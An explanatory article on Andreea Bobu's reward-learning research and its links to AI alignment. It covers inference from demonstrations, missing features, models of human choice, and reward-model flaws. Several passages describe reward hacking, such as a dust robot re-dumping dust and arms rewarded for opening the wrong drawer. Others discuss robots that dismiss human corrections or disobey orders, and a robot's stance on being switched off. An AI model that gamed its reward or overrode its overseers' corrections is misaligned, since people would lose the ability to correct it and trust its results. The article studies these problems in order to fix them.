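# Andreea Bobu's reward learning research and what it shows about AI alignment

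## What problem do Bobu's robots share with AI alignment?

Andreea Bobu, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), studies reward learning, in which a machine infers a person's goals from what the person does. The person might demonstrate a task, push a robot's arm onto a better path or choose the better of two attempts. Developers train chatbots with a version of the same method. Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, disagree about how much this method can achieve. Bobu's experiments bear on that disagreement because her tasks are small enough that the experimenter can tell participants what to aim for and then measure how far the robot's inference is from that goal.

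In her talks and writing, Bobu returns to an incident in which an assistive robot arm moved a cup to within inches of her face. She calls the motion "technically collision-free" in *Aligning Robot and Human Representations*, the abstract of a talk at MIT. The robot had not malfunctioned, but it had no notion of personal space, so its objective did not favour a path at arm's length over one close to her face.

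In her doctoral dissertation, *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (2023), Bobu treats the episode as typical. Almost any designer will think of efficient movement and the angle of the cup. But one user cares how close the arm comes, another doesn't want coffee carried over an expensive laptop, and what counts as "close" varies with the person and setting. Bobu doubts that anyone could list in advance everything users care about.

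### Inferring a reward from one demonstration

In reward learning, designers leave part of the specification open, and the robot fills it in from the user's behaviour. A reward function scores states or behaviours by how much the person wants them. A feature is a measurable aspect of the task that may matter to the person, and a robot's representation is the set of features it uses to describe a situation.

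A designer could skip the reward and have the robot copy the user's movements. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), a survey of more than 100 papers, compares this with learning a reward. Imitation needs no model of the person, but the robot also copies the person's mistakes and copes badly when conditions change. A learned reward captures why a movement was good, so it can carry over to new situations, but the learner needs a model of how people's behaviour relates to their wishes.

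The standard task in Bobu's early work is carrying coffee. An arm takes a cup from a shelf down to a table, with a laptop in between. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, describe each possible path x by three features. Effort is the sum of squared velocities along the path, so a low value means efficient movement. Height is the summed distance between the cup and the table. The laptop feature adds up how far the cup intrudes, at each moment, into an imaginary sphere around the laptop, and it is zero for a path that stays outside. A weighted sum of the three gives the cost of the path:

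C(x) = θ₁ · effort(x) + θ₂ · height(x) + θ₃ · laptop(x)

The reward is the same quantity with its sign reversed. The designer fixes the features, and the learner has to find the weights θ.

To get from a demonstration to the weights, the learner needs to know how likely a person with given weights would be to produce that demonstration. Nobody guides a robot arm perfectly, so the usual model allows for error. Under Boltzmann rationality, people choose options with probability proportional to the exponential of their reward:

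P(x | θ, β) = exp(−β · C(x)) / Σ exp(−β · C(x′))

The sum runs over all paths x′ the person could have chosen. The rationality parameter β describes how reliably the person picks good paths. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person becomes nearly certain to choose the best path.

A small case with made-up figures shows the formula at work. Suppose only three paths exist and the learner is comparing two candidate weightings of effort, height and laptop. The "keep it low" weighting is (0.8, 0.6, 0), and the "mind the laptop" weighting is (0.6, 0, 0.8). With β set to 1, the formula yields these probabilities:

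| Path | Effort | Height | Laptop | Probability under "keep it low" | Probability under "mind the laptop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across the laptop | 1 | 2 | 2 | 44% | 23% |
| Around the laptop | 2 | 2 | 0 | 20% | 64% |
| Down first, then across | 2 | 1 | 2 | 36% | 13% |

The user now guides the cup around the laptop. The penalty for that path is 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.8 under "keep it low" and only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 under "mind the laptop". If the learner began with both weightings at 50%, Bayes' rule raises the probability of "mind the laptop" to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.20), or about 76%. The learner can't be certain, because one in five users who cared only about effort and height would have taken the same detour. A second demonstration along the same path would raise the probability to 91%.

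The result depends heavily on β. If the learner takes the user to be more reliable and sets β to 3, the single detour raises the probability of "mind the laptop" to 94%. At β = 0, the demonstration carries no information and the odds stay even. Multiplying every weight by some number and dividing β by the same number leaves all the predictions unchanged, so Bobu and colleagues hold the weights to a fixed overall length, as both candidates above do.

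A real arm has infinitely many possible paths, so nobody can compute the sum exactly. The 2020 team approximated it with 1,500 sample paths, made by drawing random weightings and running a path optimiser on each. They also restricted θ and β to a grid and gave all the values equal probability at the start. They recruited 12 people to guide a seven-jointed arm by hand, with a cup of coffee in its grip, from the upper shelf to just above the table. When a simulated, flawless demonstration kept the cup close to the table, the calculation gave most of the probability to the height weight and the highest β in the grid. For a real person's shakier demonstration of the same preference, it favoured the same weight with less confidence. So the method works when the robot has the feature that the person cares about.

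Users can also correct the arm while it moves. In the simplest version the learner estimates the path that the push was aiming for, compares its features with those of the planned path, and shifts the weights accordingly:

new θ = old θ − α · (features of corrected path − features of planned path)

The number α sets the step size. A push towards the table lowers the height feature, so the weight on height goes up and the arm plans a new path closer to the table.

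### The same inference in IRL, IRD and RLHF

The coffee calculation is an example of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which is reward learning from observed behaviour. The learner assumes that the behaviour roughly maximises some unknown reward and looks for the reward that would explain it. Bayesian versions, like the one above, keep a probability for every candidate reward, while others choose a single best guess.

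Inverse reward design (IRD) starts with a reward function that a designer has written. The learner treats it as evidence about the reward function the designer intended, assuming that it led to roughly the right behaviour in the settings the designer had in mind.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two outputs and mark the better one. Developers fit a reward model to those judgements and then train the system to score well on it. The Boltzmann formula also applies to comparisons, with only two terms in the sum. With β again at 1, a "keep it low" user would prefer the detour to the straight path 31% of the time, and a "mind the laptop" user would prefer it 73% of the time. If the user picks the detour once, the learner's belief in "mind the laptop" rises from 50% to 70%. This is slightly less than after the demonstration, because the user has rejected one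 alternative instead of two.

Anca Dragan, who supervised Bobu's doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, describes the shared problem in *Optimized Misalignment*, a talk on the website of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. She says the reward function exists, "but it's in the person's head", so an agent has to optimise it without observing it. What people do, say, choose or write down is evidence about the reward, and the agent needs a model of human behaviour to interpret that evidence. Dragan says the Boltzmann model is the typical choice, and calls it wrong but sometimes useful.

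All three methods therefore share the same weak points. The coffee calculation assumed that the user's real weighting was among the candidates, that users choose paths as the Boltzmann formula predicts, and that the user was attending to effort, height and the laptop. If she had gone around the laptop to keep hot coffee away from her body, the calculation would still have assigned 76% to a preference she did not have.

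Bobu herself connects her work to alignment. In their survey, she and her colleagues list help with "value alignment" as the first benefit of a representation that matches the human's. By value alignment they mean good performance on the objective a person really has. They illustrate the benefit with a well-known case of reward hacking, where a system scores well on its written reward while defeating the purpose. A robot with the reward "maximize dust collected off the floor" does best by dumping dust and sweeping it up again. They attribute this partly to the representation on which the reward is built, which includes the amount of dust collected but omits things like covering the whole house or adding no new dirt.

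The two problems are similar in structure but very different in scale. The coffee robot has three features that someone chose and named. A chatbot's reward model is a large neural network with no such list, and developers train it on judgements from many people.

### Bobu and the alignment field

Bobu worked on medical imaging as an MIT undergraduate before moving to robotics. In the laboratory profile *Human Centric Robot Learning with MIT CSAIL Assistant Professor Andreea Bobu*, Woods writes that both fields have to learn a lot from very little data, because hospital scans are scarce and people have limited patience with robots. According to her CV, Bobu received her doctorate from Berkeley in 2023, spent a year as a research scientist at the AI Institute, a robotics laboratory, and joined MIT's aeronautics and astronautics department in 2024. There she runs the Collaborative Learning and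 Autonomy Research Lab (CLEAR Lab).

Bobu lists three aims on her research page: to find the right data for supervising agents, whether it comes directly from people or from prior knowledge; to let humans and robots develop a shared representation of a task together; and to measure and repair the misalignment that results from different ways of modelling people. Her work now extends beyond robot arms. In 2026 she announced a paper on recovering when a reward model is misaligned, and another on how AI agents that operate computers can recover from harmful actions. The second includes a dataset of over 1,000 human judgements about which recovery people prefer.

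Bobu has documented links to the alignment field, most of them modest. She spoke to a University of Utah course on human-AI alignment in 2022 and at the 2023 workshop of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Berkeley group that Stuart Russell founded. The 2023 survey lists Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, among its supporters, along with the US Air Force's research office and the National Science Foundation. The footnote does not break down the funding by author, and the survey has five. Bobu also has a mentor profile at MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to alignment research with experienced mentors.

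Bobu also has personal ties to alignment researchers. In her talk, Dragan says that robotics gave her a way "to do alignment in the near term", and she announces that she is taking leave from Berkeley to become director for AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Rohin Shah, who describes himself as a research scientist on DeepMind's technical AGI safety team, co-wrote a 2023 paper with Bobu on learning representations from people's judgements of similarity. He also writes summaries for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest for alignment researchers. *Newsletter #110* included his summary of one of Bobu's papers, on teaching a robot features it lacks, among its highlights.

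When Bobu discusses alignment, she focuses mostly on people and the data they produce. "I don't think we should treat human data as coming from an oracle," she told Woods, adding that humans are "imperfect, messy, and biased" and that algorithms built on their data will be imperfect too. In a 2024 TEDx talk she said more bluntly, "we are the problem." In November 2025 she discussed system design and privacy on *Generations in Dialogue*, a podcast of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. AIhub's page for the episode also lists as a topic the gap between what people think they are programming and what they have programmed, which is a fair description of reward misspecification.

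Bobu's published goal is for agents to behave in ways "consistent with human expectations", for expert designers and novices alike. The physical harms she describes in the introduction to her dissertation include the cup near the face, a self-driving car that killed a jaywalking pedestrian, and a flight-control system that counteracted its pilots' commands until the aircraft dived into the ocean. She offers these as motivation, not as findings. She takes no position on catastrophic risk from advanced AI or on how governments should regulate it in that introduction, on her research page, or in the laboratory profile, and her interest in alignment is not evidence that she holds one.

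Other roboticists do make that wider connection. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) count misalignment among the main risks of robots that can attempt any task, and they invite the AI safety community to work on it. Some of their examples resemble Bobu's, such as a robot that picks up a bag of chips but crushes the contents. They also count power seeking, deception and collusion between machines as misalignment. Bobu did not co-write the paper, but one of its five authors, Andrea Bajcsy, worked with her on the 2020 coffee experiments.

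## What happens when people want something the robot cannot represent?

The coffee robot could only choose among the weightings its designers had supplied, even if the user chose her path for some other reason. Inverse reward design was an early attempt to make robots cautious about things their designers had left out, and it partly works.

### Lava and the limits of inverse reward design

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. She thinks only of grass, dirt and targets, so her reward function contains no penalty for lava. A robot that takes her reward function literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest route.

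IRD takes Alice's reward as evidence of what she wanted on the maps she had in mind, and gives each candidate set of true weights w a probability:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)

Here w̃ stands for the weights Alice wrote and M̃ for her training maps. The vector φ̃ holds the average feature totals when a robot follows her reward on those maps, and β measures how good she is at designing rewards. Z(w) sums the same exponential over all the rewards she could have written, so a candidate w does not become more likely just by scoring every behaviour highly.

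The training maps contain no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero. The formula multiplies each candidate's lava weight by that zero, so Alice's reward provides no evidence about lava. Some of the surviving candidates make lava harmless and others make it terrible.

The robot also needs a cautious way of planning. If lava weights of −10, 0 and +10 are equally likely, their average is zero, and a robot that plans using the average will cross the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot sample candidate weights and pick the path with the best worst-case score across them, so it went around the lava. They acknowledge that such a robot would also avoid a pot of gold if it had never seen one.

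In a harder test, they removed the lava feature. Each type of terrain now produced a noisy reading of 50 numbers, and Alice's reward was a formula fitted to readings from grass, dirt and targets. The robot still mostly avoided lava, because lava produced different readings and the training maps did not establish how good or bad those readings were. It did worse when a classifier first sorted every reading into grass, dirt or target.

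If lava and dirt have identical features, the formula gives them the same reward under every candidate w, so even the worst-case planner has no reason to detour around lava. Alice doesn't need to have thought of lava, but at least one of the robot's features has to respond to it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that if they had coded terrain by its red, green and blue values, probably no reward in the hypothesis space would have represented the true one well.

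A follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), lets the set of possible true rewards differ from the set the designer chooses from. This helps designers who can only write simple rewards, although someone still has to choose the larger set of possible true rewards.

### Checking whether any hypothesis fits

In their 2020 paper, Bobu and colleagues object that inverse reward design (IRD) and Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning try to identify which hypothesis is correct but never check "whether any hypothesis is correct". Anca Dragan co-wrote both the IRD paper and the 2020 paper that criticizes it.

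Suppose the user in the coffee example wants hot coffee kept away from her body, which neither of the two made-up weightings, "keep it low" and "mind the laptop", accounts for. She lifts the cup along a high, roundabout path that still crosses the laptop. This path has an effort of 3, a height of 3 and a laptop score of 2. When it is added to the original three paths, both weightings rate it as bad, and with β fixed at 3, each gives it a probability of around one in a thousand. But Bayes' rule only compares the candidate weightings with each other, and "mind the laptop" gives the path a slightly higher probability, so the probability of that weighting rises from 50% to 61% and the robot becomes more convinced that she wants to protect the laptop, even though she carried coffee over it.

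Bobu addresses this by inferring β along with the weights. Suppose β could be 0, 1 or 3, and all six combinations of weighting and β start equally likely. After the user takes the high path, the robot assigns 81% of the probability to β = 0, which describes a user who moves at random. If the user had gone around the laptop instead, the robot would have assigned only 22% to β = 0, and the most likely combination would have been "mind the laptop" with β = 3.

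This gives β a second meaning, because even a careful person looks random to a robot that lacks the feature she cares about. A low β under every weighting suggests that the robot is missing a feature. Bobu and colleagues call β the robot's "situational confidence". Their experiments used 19 weightings and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. In one simulation, a flawless demonstration kept the cup away from a person's body, which the robot had no feature for. The robot's probability spread over all the weightings at the lowest values of β.

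Joint inference is too slow to run while someone is pushing on the arm. For corrections, the team used a shortcut from an earlier version of the work, which Bobu presented at the 2018 Conference on Robot Learning. It assumes that people decide what change in the features they want and then try to get it with little effort:

β = k / (2λ(|u|² − |u*|²))

The push is u, measured as torques on the arm's joints, and u* is the smallest push that would have changed the features by the same amount. k is the number of joints, and λ measures how much people mind the effort. With k = 7 and λ = 1, an effort gap of 0.1 gives a β of 35, while a gap of 7 gives 0.5. Someone who wants the cup nearer the table will push almost straight down, so the gap is small. Someone twisting the cup upright may also lower it a little, but most of her effort doesn't change its height, so the gap is large and β is low.

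The robot compares β with values from earlier pushes whose purpose the experimenters knew, and estimates how likely it is that its features explain the new one. It then scales down the usual change in the weights accordingly. If the push is certainly unexplained, the weights stay where they were. (The team estimated β separately for each feature, since people tend to disturb several at once.)

### What the robot studies found

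The 12 people guided the coffee arm by hand in four scenarios. When they had to keep the cup away from the laptop, which the robot had a feature for, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led to the right weighting with high confidence. The other two came too close to the laptop. When people had to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot couldn't represent, β was low under every weighting, as the team had predicted.

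The team then changed the starting position and repeated the body task. This time some people's paths avoided the laptop as well as their bodies. From a demonstration like this, the robot concluded with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Distance from the laptop was correlated with distance from the body, so the feature the robot had could explain the path, and β was high despite the error. Other people took a shorter path past the laptop, and β was correctly low for their demonstrations. With all 12 demonstrations combined, confidence stayed low overall, though it was somewhat higher for the laptop.

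Bobu and colleagues call this a limitation but consider the results reasonable, because a robot that avoids the laptop may still do its original task well. That is true only while the person and the laptop stay where they are. If someone moves the laptop, the robot will avoid its new position and may carry the coffee past the person's chest.

The method can also raise a false alarm when the robot has the right feature. Since the height feature is a sum over the whole path, the ideal path drops to the table at once and stays there, but most people lowered the cup gradually. One such demonstration wasn't enough for the robot to identify the feature clearly, although all 12 together were. Bobu and colleagues say that their method can't tell a missing feature from a wrong model of how people behave.

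For corrections, the team recorded single pushes from 12 more people, then varied which features the inference could use. The estimated β was significantly higher when the relevant feature was available (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). Pushes that the available features could not explain still changed the other features noticeably, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned things people had not meant to teach it.

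A final study tested this during live learning. Twelve participants corrected an arm that carried a cup too high or held it at the wrong angle, while the robot either kept β fixed or estimated it. The experimenters showed participants the target path beforehand so they could measure regret, here the difference in features between that path and the robot's. Estimating β reduced regret when the robot lacked the relevant feature (p = 0.001) and made no detectable difference when it had the feature (p = 0.9991). Participants also noticed less unintended learning when the robot estimated β (p = 0.0046). They did not find that it did the task any closer to the way they wanted (p = 0.348), which makes sense, because ignoring a misleading push doesn't supply the missing feature. Bobu later worked on teaching robots new features.

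These tasks had only a few features. Bobu and colleagues warn that the problem gets harder to detect as the hypothesis space gets richer, because some hypothesis may always fit what the person did. They expect robots with richer spaces to need more data, and more varied data, to rule out every wrong hypothesis. So giving the robot a more flexible model, which is one natural response to missing features, also makes it harder to detect when features are still missing.

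### Ask, obey or carry on?

Bobu and colleagues allow for different responses to a low β, depending on the situation. They suggest that the robot stop and ask for clarification when it is working on something together with a person. When the robot is doing a task close to a person who occasionally corrects it, they say it may be appropriate to "simply dismiss" corrections it can't explain and carry on.

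The second option seems to be in tension with *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), which models a person who gives orders and a robot that decides whether to follow them. If the robot's model is right and the person sometimes makes mistakes, a robot that acts on the person's inferred preferences will do better on average than one that obeys every order. But in the paper's simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed more than they should have, and sometimes did worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features erred towards obedience and still did better than robots that always obeyed.

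Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first few orders (ten, in their simulation) and checks each time whether it would have chosen the same action based on that order alone. A robot with the right features would nearly always choose the same action, so a robot that often would have chosen differently should assume that its model is wrong and keep obeying.

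Both groups therefore look for human input that no hypothesis explains, but Milli's robot responds by obeying, while Bobu's may ignore the person. This is partly because an order names a complete action, which a robot can carry out without understanding it, while a push only moves the arm for a moment. Bobu's arm gives way and then returns to its planned path. That is the right response if someone bumped the arm by accident, but not if she pushed it because the coffee was about to spill on her, and β could be low in either case.

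Stopping to ask seems like the better default when a mistake could hurt someone. Low confidence is evidence that the robot's objective leaves something out, which weakens the case for continuing with a plan based on that objective. The user study doesn't settle this, because it tested only whether the robot should learn less from pushes it can't explain.

Something similar applies to the off-switch game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model of a robot that decides whether to let a person turn it off. According to Milli and colleagues' summary, the robot's obedience depends on how uncertain it is about the person's goals and how rational the person is. But a robot with a missing feature can lose its uncertainty merely because the evidence favours the least bad of its candidate goals. A low β would still give it a reason to defer. Bobu's experiments don't test this because they involve cups,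 not shutdown.

Bobu has since worked on when language-model agents should ask users questions. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a Cambridge-led paper with Bobu as joint senior adviser, describes an agent that estimates how much an answer would improve its decision and asks only if the gain outweighs the burden on the user. Suppose the agent considers two possibilities equally likely, and one question would reveal which is correct. If a correct medical diagnosis is worth 10 points and a correct guess in an animal game is worth 1, asking raises the expected score by 5 points for the diagnosis and 0.5 for the game. If each question subtracts one point, the agent should ask before making the diagnosis but guess the animal without asking.

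This method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions, across guessing games, diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. It is more sensitive to the stakes than a fixed confidence threshold. However, the agent considers only a given list of possible intents, such as 15 diseases, so the objection to IRD applies here too. If the patient has a sixteenth disease, the agent may become confident in one of the 15 and stop asking. More reasoning doesn't automatically help. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) found in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* that ordinary reasoning agents asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort increased.

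### When optimisation finds the gap

A missing feature does more damage when a system optimises hard. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) formalise an old argument about this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, the agent's objective includes only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. If the agent settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum, because otherwise the agent could reduce that attribute further to improve one that its objective includes.

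One of their examples is a recommendation system whose designer values ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100, so the best result is 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that optimises only revenue and engagement will push each to about 7.1 and, if zero is the floor, leave the other two at zero, for a total of about 14. Whether this is worse than not optimising at all depends on the starting point and on how low the neglected attributes can go.

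A recent experiment with Robometer, a reward model that uses video to score a robot's progress on a written instruction, shows a less obvious way for this to go wrong. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, including Bobu, trained it on over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot (*Robometer*, 2026). They knew that such models can reward the wrong action. They criticised a rival model, RoboReward, for often giving top marks to a robot that picked up the wrong object, and they trained Robometer to give no reward for doing a different task correctly.

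Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, then used Robometer to train a simulated arm to open the middle one of several drawers. They compared this with training on the simulator's record of whether the right drawer had opened, and also ran the resulting policies on a real arm.

| Trained on | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
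| Nothing further | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True task completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Developers usually check whether the reward model separates successes from failures and whether success rises during training. Robometer passed both checks. Given a random success and a random failure from the untrained arm, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. But when the failure involved the wrong drawer, it did so 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The average hid this problem because most failures involved little progress of any kind and were easy to recognise.

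Both outcomes became more common because they scored above the overall average. Successes averaged 0.64, attempts that opened the wrong drawer 0.61, and all attempts together 0.32. Gentle optimisation makes an outcome more frequent if it scores higher than the attempts it can replace, so opening the wrong drawer only had to score higher than the many attempts in which the arm achieved very little.

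Luo and colleagues applied this rule to a second task, in which an arm had to stack a particular cube next to a decoy. Before training, they predicted that wrong stacks would increase in one of three arrangements. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two.

CriticHack adds two things to the omitted-variables argument. First, resources in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model shift from what the objective omits to what it includes, whereas in CriticHack successes and wrong-drawer failures both became more common as low-scoring failures became rarer. A rising success rate therefore did not mean that wrong-drawer failures were falling. Second, the reward included the instruction. Robometer received it and had learned the general task, but was poor at identifying which drawer the words referred to.

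According to *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026), a critic named Neth argued that the earlier model covers only objectives that ignore some attributes entirely, and leaves out those that respond to every attribute in an oversimplified way. Cross and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, some objectives sensitive to every attribute can also be catastrophic under unlimited optimisation, but they do not show that training is likely to produce such objectives. CriticHack provides a much milder example from a reward model that people use.

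Luo and colleagues also found a fix. After each attempt, they returned every object the instruction hadn't named to its original place in the simulator, rendered the images again and had Robometer score those. Training on the new scores raised success to 31.3% and left wrong-drawer failures at 16.0%, close to the results of training on true completion. They also recommend a check before training that compares the average score of wrong-object attempts with that of the attempts they could replace. The check predicted correctly in all nine of their studies, but it requires someone to label the wrong-object attempts, so they must already know to look for that mistake.

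## How far can feedback be trusted when the model of human choice is wrong?

A robot can have a feature for everything a person cares about and still misread what she wants if its model of how she chooses is wrong. The usual model, Boltzmann rationality, is based on an idea from mathematical psychology and economics, where it described choices between separate options. A robot arm's possible paths vary continuously, and this alone can make the model's predictions wrong.

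### Near-copies and the LESS correction

Suppose someone can go left or right around an obstacle and both ways are equally good. Boltzmann rationality gives each a probability of 50%. If there are two more equally good paths on the right that barely differ from the first, each of the four gets 25%. The predicted chance of going left has halved, even though the person faces much the same choice. Economists have discussed this duplicates problem since at least 1960. It matters for robots because every path has near-copies, and some have many more than others.

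Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, propose dividing each path's exponentiated reward by the density of similar paths:

P(x | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β · C(x)) / Σ s(x, x′)

The sum runs over all available paths x′, and s measures how similar the features of x and x′ are. If the three right-hand paths count as identical, each has a density of 3 and the left-hand path has a density of 1. The three then share the probability of a single option, so the chance of going left returns to 50%.

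The team recruited 80 people online to choose a path across a grid, and excluded three who failed an attention check. In the control trial, with one good path on each side, 47.5% went left, so people chose left 0.475 / 0.525 = 0.905 times as often as right. A second group also saw two near-copies of the right-hand path. Boltzmann rationality predicts that 0.905 / (0.905 + 3) = 23% of this group will go left, while LESS still predicts 47.5%. Of the 37 people in the group, 41% went left.

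The result differs significantly from the Boltzmann prediction (p < 0.05) but not from the LESS prediction (p = 0.4). A sample of 37 can't show that LESS is exactly right, and both predictions depend on a ratio estimated from only 40 people. Participants also favoured one of the three right-hand paths, which neither model predicted. Still, the Boltzmann prediction was clearly less accurate than the LESS prediction.

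The same fault affects what a robot learns. If a demonstration has many near-copies, they would all score well under the correct weights, so the formula gives the demonstration a low probability and the robot learns too little from it. The robot learns too much from a demonstration with few near-copies. Bobu and colleagues simulated 1,200 sets of demonstrations from people who followed LESS and 1,200 from people who followed the Boltzmann model. In each case, the robot inferred the reward more accurately when it assumed the model that had generated the data, so LESS is an improvement only to the extent that real people choose the way it predicts.

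The evidence from a real seven-jointed arm is mixed. Twelve people demonstrated how to carry a mug close to the table, away from a laptop or away from their own bodies. The team didn't know anyone's true weights, so they measured how consistent the robot's inferences were when it approximated the formula with different random samples of paths. For single demonstrations of the laptop task, LESS was more consistent than Boltzmann inference with 10, 30 or 100 sample paths, but not with 300. When the team pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, Boltzmann inference was more consistent. Consistency is also a weak substitute for accuracy, since a method could reach the same wrong answer every time.

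### Why more observation doesn't settle the matter

LESS replaces one fixed model of choice with another. A more ambitious method would learn both the model and the person's goals from her behaviour. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't determine both.

A "planner" here is whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including all her biases. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Suppose a user always carries coffee around the laptop. She may want to protect it and be good at getting what she wants. She may want to soak it and reliably do the opposite of what would achieve her aims. Or she may want nothing and just move that way. The three explanations predict the same movements in every situation, so the robot can't rule any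 of them out by watching for longer.

Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't reliably identify the true one. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds little more than two minus signs, so the resulting explanation is about as simple as the original. The explanation without any goals may be simpler than the truth, because it needs no separate account of human biases. Armstrong and Mindermann's case for this last point is less rigorous. They argue that the true explanation is complicated but don't prove it, and measures of simplicity depend on the programming language used to write the explanations down.

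Bobu's earlier method can infer the weights and β together without contradicting the theorem, because it assumes that β isn't negative. Reversing the signs of β and every weight would leave all the probabilities in the Boltzmann formula unchanged, so by excluding negative values the designer assumes that people tend towards what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption "normative", because no amount of observation could establish it. They don't think the problem is hopeless. People routinely judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share some such assumptions, though a designer still has to choose which ones to build in.

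### Indifference or inattention?

A narrower version of the problem arises even if people never act against their own aims. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give each feature its own β, which represents how carefully the person attends to that feature:

P(x | θ, β) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁(x) + β₂θ₂φ₂(x) + …)

Here φ₁(x) is the value of the first feature on path x, and θ₁ is its weight in the reward. Behaviour depends only on the product of weight and attention, so a weight of 0.8 with an attention of 0.5 produces the same demonstrations as a weight of 0.4 with an attention of 1. If the product for the laptop is near zero, the user may not care about the laptop, or she may have been too busy keeping the cup upright to think about it.

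Their method measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations. Someone who is controlling the distance to the laptop will keep it fairly steady. The robot compares this variation with that of simulated demonstrators who did or didn't pursue the feature. When the variation is high, the robot can't tell whether the person didn't care about the feature or wasn't paying attention to it, so it names the feature ("I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop") and requests new demonstrations. It then learns from both sets, assuming that the person attended closely to the named feature in the new demonstrations but not in the old ones. Features that nobody cares about also vary widely, so a language model removes those that seem irrelevant to the task before the robot asks anything.

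In the user study, 12 people guided a real robot arm in three conditions. The robot either named the feature, carried out the task so they could watch its mistakes, or only asked for more demonstrations. On a scale where 1 is the full range between the best and worst test paths, reward rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.016 when people watched it and by 0.018 when it only asked for more demonstrations (F(2,22) = 14.94, p < 0.001). The gain from naming the feature was therefore only about 2% of the range.

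Much of that gain came from how the robot interpreted the demonstrations. When the team treated old and new demonstrations alike, the change with an explanation was −0.017, about the same as in the other conditions. When they applied the special weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant (p ≥ 0.183). Merker and colleagues defend using the weighting only after an explanation, because the robot otherwise has no grounds to believe that the person was attending to that feature. That seems reasonable, but it means the study is better evidence that it helps to tell the robot what a demonstration is about than that explanations make people much better teachers.

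The explanations changed what people did. Those who received them mostly reported emphasising the feature the robot had named, while those who watched the robot often misidentified the problem. But explanations didn't measurably reduce the workload, and five people preferred explanations while five preferred watching the robot.

The experimenters supplied the four candidate features and made sure the explanation always named the right one. They also told participants beforehand that all four mattered. Nobody was supposed to be indifferent, so the study couldn't show whether the method recognises indifference. Merker and colleagues suggest that a future version could first ask whether the feature matters at all. This would avoid the ambiguity by adding the assumption that people's answers reflect what they want.

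### How much does a small error matter?

No model of human choice will be perfect, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause small errors in the inferred reward. A person who looks only four steps ahead might walk to a nearby reward without noticing a larger one further away. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality will then infer that the near reward is worth almost as much as the far one. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, use a case like this to explain their simulation results. In the simulations, wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality did far more damage than the irrationality itself, so a learner that models a bias can often correct for it.

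Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, have both bad and good news. The bad news is that, for any assumed model and any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong. They construct this person by altering her behaviour at precisely the actions in the data, which they consider unlikely to happen in practice. The good news is a bound that holds under further assumptions:

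expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) · D

D measures how far the person's real behaviour diverges from the model, averaged over the situations she encounters. The constant c measures how sharply behaviour distinguishes one reward from another. If D is 0.01 and c is 1, the expected squared error is at most 0.02. If D stays the same but c is only 0.01, the limit rises to 2, which is large enough for the inferred weights to be at right angles to the true ones when both weight vectors have length 1. The bound is useful only if behaviour is reasonably informative about the reward.

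They tested the idea on grid mazes and on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. Ten people played the game, and the team trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the learner's assumed model moved from near-perfect play towards the imitation, its estimate of the pad's location improved steadily. This result is encouraging, but the learner had to infer only one number, and the experimenters improved the assumed model by mixing in more of the correct one. A researcher who has only an imperfect model of people doesn't know which changes would improve it.

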